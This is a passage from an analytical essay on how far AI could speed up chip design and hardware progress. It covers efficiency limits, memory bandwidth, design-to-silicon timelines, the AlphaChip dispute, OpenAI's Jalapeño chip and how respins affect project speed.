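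In 2019, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff made an early version of this argument, which they called the "accelerator wall". They argued that designers eventually run out of ways to fit a chip to its task, and progress then depends on better transistors again. For example, Nvidia's first matrix units removed most of the instruction overhead, so later ones could remove only what was left. A new kind of AI model could create new opportunities for specialization, but it could also make today's specialized circuits less useful.

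Physics allows much larger gains. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures the room for improvement in calculations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 200-fold for the current type of chip. Beyond the current type of chip, it uses Landauer's limit, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If an 8-bit calculation erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips now perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

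Both figures cover manufacturing as well as design. If Dally is right that design can supply a factor of about ten, the remaining factor of 20 within the current type of chip would have to come mainly from better manufacturing processes, and getting near Landauer's limit would require devices that nobody makes today. Both figures also measure energy rather than cost, and a chip that saves a lot of energy could still be expensive to make.

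### Memory brings the wafers back

Faster arithmetic is useful only if the chip can get data from memory fast enough to keep up. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.4 years, but their *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which they can read from external memory, doubled only every 3.4 years.

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it has to do about 300 calculations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it generates text for a single user, it reads each two-byte weight, multiplies once and adds once. That is one calculation per byte, or 0.3% of what the arithmetic units can do. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Shorter numbers also help, since a 4-bit weight takes a quarter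 as long to read as a 16-bit one. But if a chip spends half its time waiting for memory, speeding up its arithmetic tenfold makes the chip only 1.8 times as fast.

Memory bandwidth improves largely through manufacturing. In 2016, for example, Nvidia more than doubled it by adopting high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and places them beside the processor. Its best datacenter GPU could then read 732 billion bytes a second, up from 333 billion for the best of the previous generation. Taller stacks, denser connections and memory on top of the processor all require new processes and packaging, which engineers have to develop on real wafers.

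### How far this route raises the limit

A tenfold gain from design would equal six or seven years of progress at the recent pace of 41 to 49% a year. A shortage of wafers would do little to prevent it. If chip design has the assumed cognitive share of 0.9 and an elasticity of 0.7, cognitive labor could grow 4,800-fold before effective returns fell to 1, but the possible improvements would run out much sooner.

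AI researchers could achieve the gain sooner, but each new design would still need about a year to get from tape-out to a commercial yield. If the remaining improvements required two generations of chips, and the second had to wait for results from the first, they would take at least two years even with instant design work.

Chips ten times as good would let the same budget run ten times as many AI researchers, but this would barely speed up research on manufacturing processes. With a cognitive share of 0.6, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and fixed experimental capacity, increasing cognitive labor from 1,000 to 10,000 times today's level raises the pace of that research only from 7.1 to 7.9 times today's.

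## What AI chip designers can do before silicon arrives

AI could speed up chip design without waiting for a fab, but the finished design still has to be made into a working chip. The table gives rough durations for taking a large processor from specification to deployment, which total 30 months. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives a range of 18 to 36 months for a new leading-edge chip and a cost of well over $400 million.

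| Step | Months | Main work | Purely computational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | Choosing the main parts and estimating their speed | Yes |
| Circuit description and verification | 11 | Writing the logic as code and searching it for errors | Almost |
| Layout | 6 | Placing the circuits and wires, then checking timing and power | Yes |
| *Tape-out* | | | |
| Masks and fabrication | 4.5 | Making the masks and processing the first wafers | No |
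| Packaging | 0.5 | Cutting out the chips and mounting them | No |
| Testing | 3 | Running real software and measuring speed, power and heat | Partly |
| Preparing volume production | 2 | Qualifying the chip and raising output | No |

Any respin adds more months. Verification takes more design time than any other task. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, an industry survey by a maker of design software, puts it at about half of project time.

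### From a written specification to a layout

The start-up Verkor has shown that an AI agent can do all the design steps for a small processor by itself. Its agent turned a 219-word specification into several finished layouts in 12 hours. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, then wrote the circuit code and a test for each part. To test the whole processor, it ran the same programs on its design and on Spike, a software model of how such a processor should behave. One comparison revealed a value in the wrong register, which the agent traced to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump in the program.

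The layout should run at 1.48 gigahertz, just below the 1.6 target, and its estimated speed is similar to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. But Krishna and colleagues did not produce a working chip, and they used an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no foundry runs. Without its memory, the processor covers only 2,809 square micrometres, so about 280,000 copies would fit on one of the largest AI chips. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites a newer version of the agent that built an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

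Designers can also test a circuit physically without a fab by loading it onto an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and AI agents extended a simple processor. The agents ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for the FPGA, but the log records only four runs on the board. FPGAs are good for finding logic errors but reveal little about the final chip's timing, power use or heat, because their circuits are so different.

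For large chips, companies use emulators, special computers that imitate the whole design. According to Siemens, which sells them, Arm used emulators to test models with more than 10 billion gates (elementary logic circuits) on realistic AI workloads. But emulators are much slower than silicon. If an emulator runs at one megahertz and the finished chip at two gigahertz, a fault that appears after an hour on the chip takes 83 days to appear in the emulator. Adding emulators lets companies test more programs at once but doesn't make a single long program finish sooner.

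Commercial AI tools now cover most of these steps. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the software maker Synopsys planned to release a system of seven specialized agents by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes models from the start-up Cognichip that analyse specifications, write and verify circuit code, and then reduce the circuit's power use and size. Cognichip says this takes days instead of months. Another start-up, ChipAgents, argues in Electronic Design's *Why AI-Driven Chip Design Requires Physics-Aware Co-Optimization* (2026) that design agents must also account for physical effects. These accounts come from the companies selling the tools, and none of the three is publicly known to have produced a working chip designed mostly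 by its agents.

Engineers already use AI widely, but mainly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 people surveyed used it beyond trials, most often to trace errors, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. Only 9% had integrated it broadly into their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure doesn't mean that most teams use agents.

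### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used an AI system, AlphaChip, for part of the layout of several real chips. A processor contains large blocks, such as memories, and their positions affect wire length and therefore the chip's speed and power use. AlphaChip places these blocks on a grid one at a time. Other software then positions the smaller circuits and calculates a score from wire length, density and congestion. AlphaChip learns from these scores which placements work well.

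In 2021, AlphaChip's developers reported in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that its layouts went into three generations of working TPUs, Google's AI processors. According to Google's measurements, reported by The Decoder, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one generation and made the wires 3.2% shorter than human experts did. In a later generation, it placed 25 blocks and made the wires 6.2% shorter.

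Outside researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the layout worse. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie and colleagues, 2024) replied that the critics' earlier tests had skipped AlphaChip's preliminary training on other layouts and used too little computing power.

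Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's pre-trained model, twice the recommended number of training rounds and newer 7-nanometer designs. Simulated annealing and the human experts still did better, with far less computing. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind the *Nature* paper, so nobody outside the company could fully check the result. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, complained about this to Communications of the ACM.

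Google and AlphaChip's critics may both be right about what they measured, because Google compared AlphaChip with its own engineers on its own chips and the critics used public designs. The dispute matters less to the pace of chip research than its prominence suggests, because neither AlphaChip nor simulated annealing needs wafers, and slightly shorter wires don't reduce the time in the fab.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

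Jalapeño, a processor for running language models, is a clearer test of the timeline because it is a complete new chip. OpenAI (2026) says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with its own models speeding up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Either figure would be fast, since a chip usually takes two to three years to design.

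It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had made the matrix units 10% smaller and another set of arithmetic units 8% smaller, but these figures measure area, not time. OpenAI also had plenty of money, no older products to stay compatible with, and a partner, Broadcom, with long experience of turning designs into silicon. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the models had shortened the schedule by a surprising amount. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI.

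By August 2026, after three months of tests on silicon, the chip was running several language models and producing more output per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI supplied the measurements, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests. AI also helped at this stage by writing much of the low-level software. In some tests, the chip's output more than doubled in less than two weeks. Testing a new chip therefore includes a good deal of mental work, which the simple division into design and physical work leaves out.

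Getting from tape-out to large-scale production will still take longer than the design did. Testing on silicon began about six months after tape-out. OpenAI could predict performance to within 5% with a simulator, but it still made a second version, which was in the fab by August and should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output scheduled for 2027 to come at the end of that year, about two years after the first tape-out. Part of that time will go to expanding production rather than to experiments.

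### Why most first chips need a respin

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5% of the 320 respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. The rate was 14.4% in 2024, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30%. But Siemens EDA began recruiting participants differently in 2024, and *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing exact figures from before and after the change.

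A first chip that needs a respin can still be useful. Jalapeño's first version ran well enough for OpenAI to develop software on it. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. These companies use their first silicon partly as a test.

Logic errors were the most common cause of respins in the 2022 survey, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, according to SemiWiki. eeNews Europe reports that they still came first in 2024. In 2026, respondents also named firmware, safety and security problems. An earlier Siemens survey suggests that better logic checks alone may not be enough. Functional errors had become less of a problem since 2012, but first-silicon success still fell because of signals that arrived too early or too late, drops in supply voltage, and faults where analog and digital circuits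 meet.

Nvidia's Blackwell shows that a chip design can pass every test of its logic and still have a flaw. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed the chip's mask to improve the yield. The design was functional, but too few of the chips on each wafer worked. Chief executive Jensen Huang later called this a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault. Press reports said the flaw delayed Blackwell by three months or more.

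SemiAnalysis reported at the time that the fix involved the top few layers of wiring. Such a fix can be quicker than a full respin if the fab has kept some unfinished wafers. A 120-day run with 75 layers averages 1.6 days per layer, so repeating the last 15 layers at that rate would take 24 days.

### Could better verification prevent most respins?

The specification and the design files usually contain all the information needed to find a logic error. The Synopsys executive attributes 70% of respins to design errors that follow changes in the specification, typically because somebody misunderstood it. AI researchers could check the code against each requirement, write many more tests and prove mathematically that parts of the circuit behave correctly.

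Some logic errors are harder to find because they involve several parts of the system. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even if every block passes its own tests. IT Brief UK notes that longer emulator runs catch some of these faults. Finding more of them takes computing power and good ideas about what to test, and AI companies have plenty of both.

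Suppose serious flaws occur independently and a first chip has three on average. Then about 5% of first chips would have none (e^−3), which matches the survey. Suppose also that 70% of the flaws are design errors and the rest are physical, such as too little voltage in one corner of the chip.

| Improvement | Average flaws per first chip | First chips that need no respin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5% |
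| Verification catches 90% of design errors | 1.1 | 33% |
| Verification catches all design errors | 0.9 | 41% |
| The same, and better physical models prevent half of the other flaws | 0.45 | 64% |

Most first chips would still need a respin even if verification of the logic were perfect, because one physical flaw is enough to require one. Perfect verification would probably also prevent many second and third respins, which are not included in the table. The inputs are rough. The 70% is an executive's summary of the causes of respins rather than a count of flaws, and the 5% reflects both planned and unplanned respins.

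The last row shows why physical simulation matters to designers as well as process engineers. *AI-powered engineering reshapes chip design* (Knight, 2026) describes software from the start-up Vinci that predicts how hardware will behave before anyone makes it. Vinci says more than 40 chip companies use it in production projects. Adoption alone doesn't establish whether the software prevents respins, but comparing similar chips designed with and without it could help to answer that.

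### What a respin does to a 30-month project

In the timeline at the start of this section, design takes 20 months and the physical stages take 10. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the project takes 11 months instead of 30, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Instant design would make it only three times as fast.

Now suppose that each respin adds six months, including the time to find the fault and test the new chips.

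| Respins | With 20 months of design | With one month of design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 11 months | 2.7 |
| 1 | 36 months | 17 months | 2.1 |
| 2 | 42 months | 23 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 48 months | 29 months | 1.7 |

These figures are for two projects that need the same number of respins. If the AI team rushes and needs one respin while the slower team needs none, the speed-up is 1.8. If AI verification prevents a respin that the slower team would have needed, the speed-up is 3.3 (36 months against 11). Preventing one respin saves the AI team six times as long as its entire design stage takes.

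Extra checking before tapeout can take more time than it saves, though. Raising the share of first chips that need no respin from 5% to 33% saves an average of 1.7 months, counting only the first respin. If the extra checking takes longer than that, the company would get a working chip sooner by taping out early and using the silicon as a test.

Cheap design work also makes it practical to tape out several versions at once. At 7 nanometers, masks and first lots for five versions would cost about $53 million, compared with the earlier estimate of $900 million for designing a new GPU. If each version had an independent 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 86%. The real chance would be lower, because designs by the same AI system would probably share some errors, and all five would rely on the same physical models.
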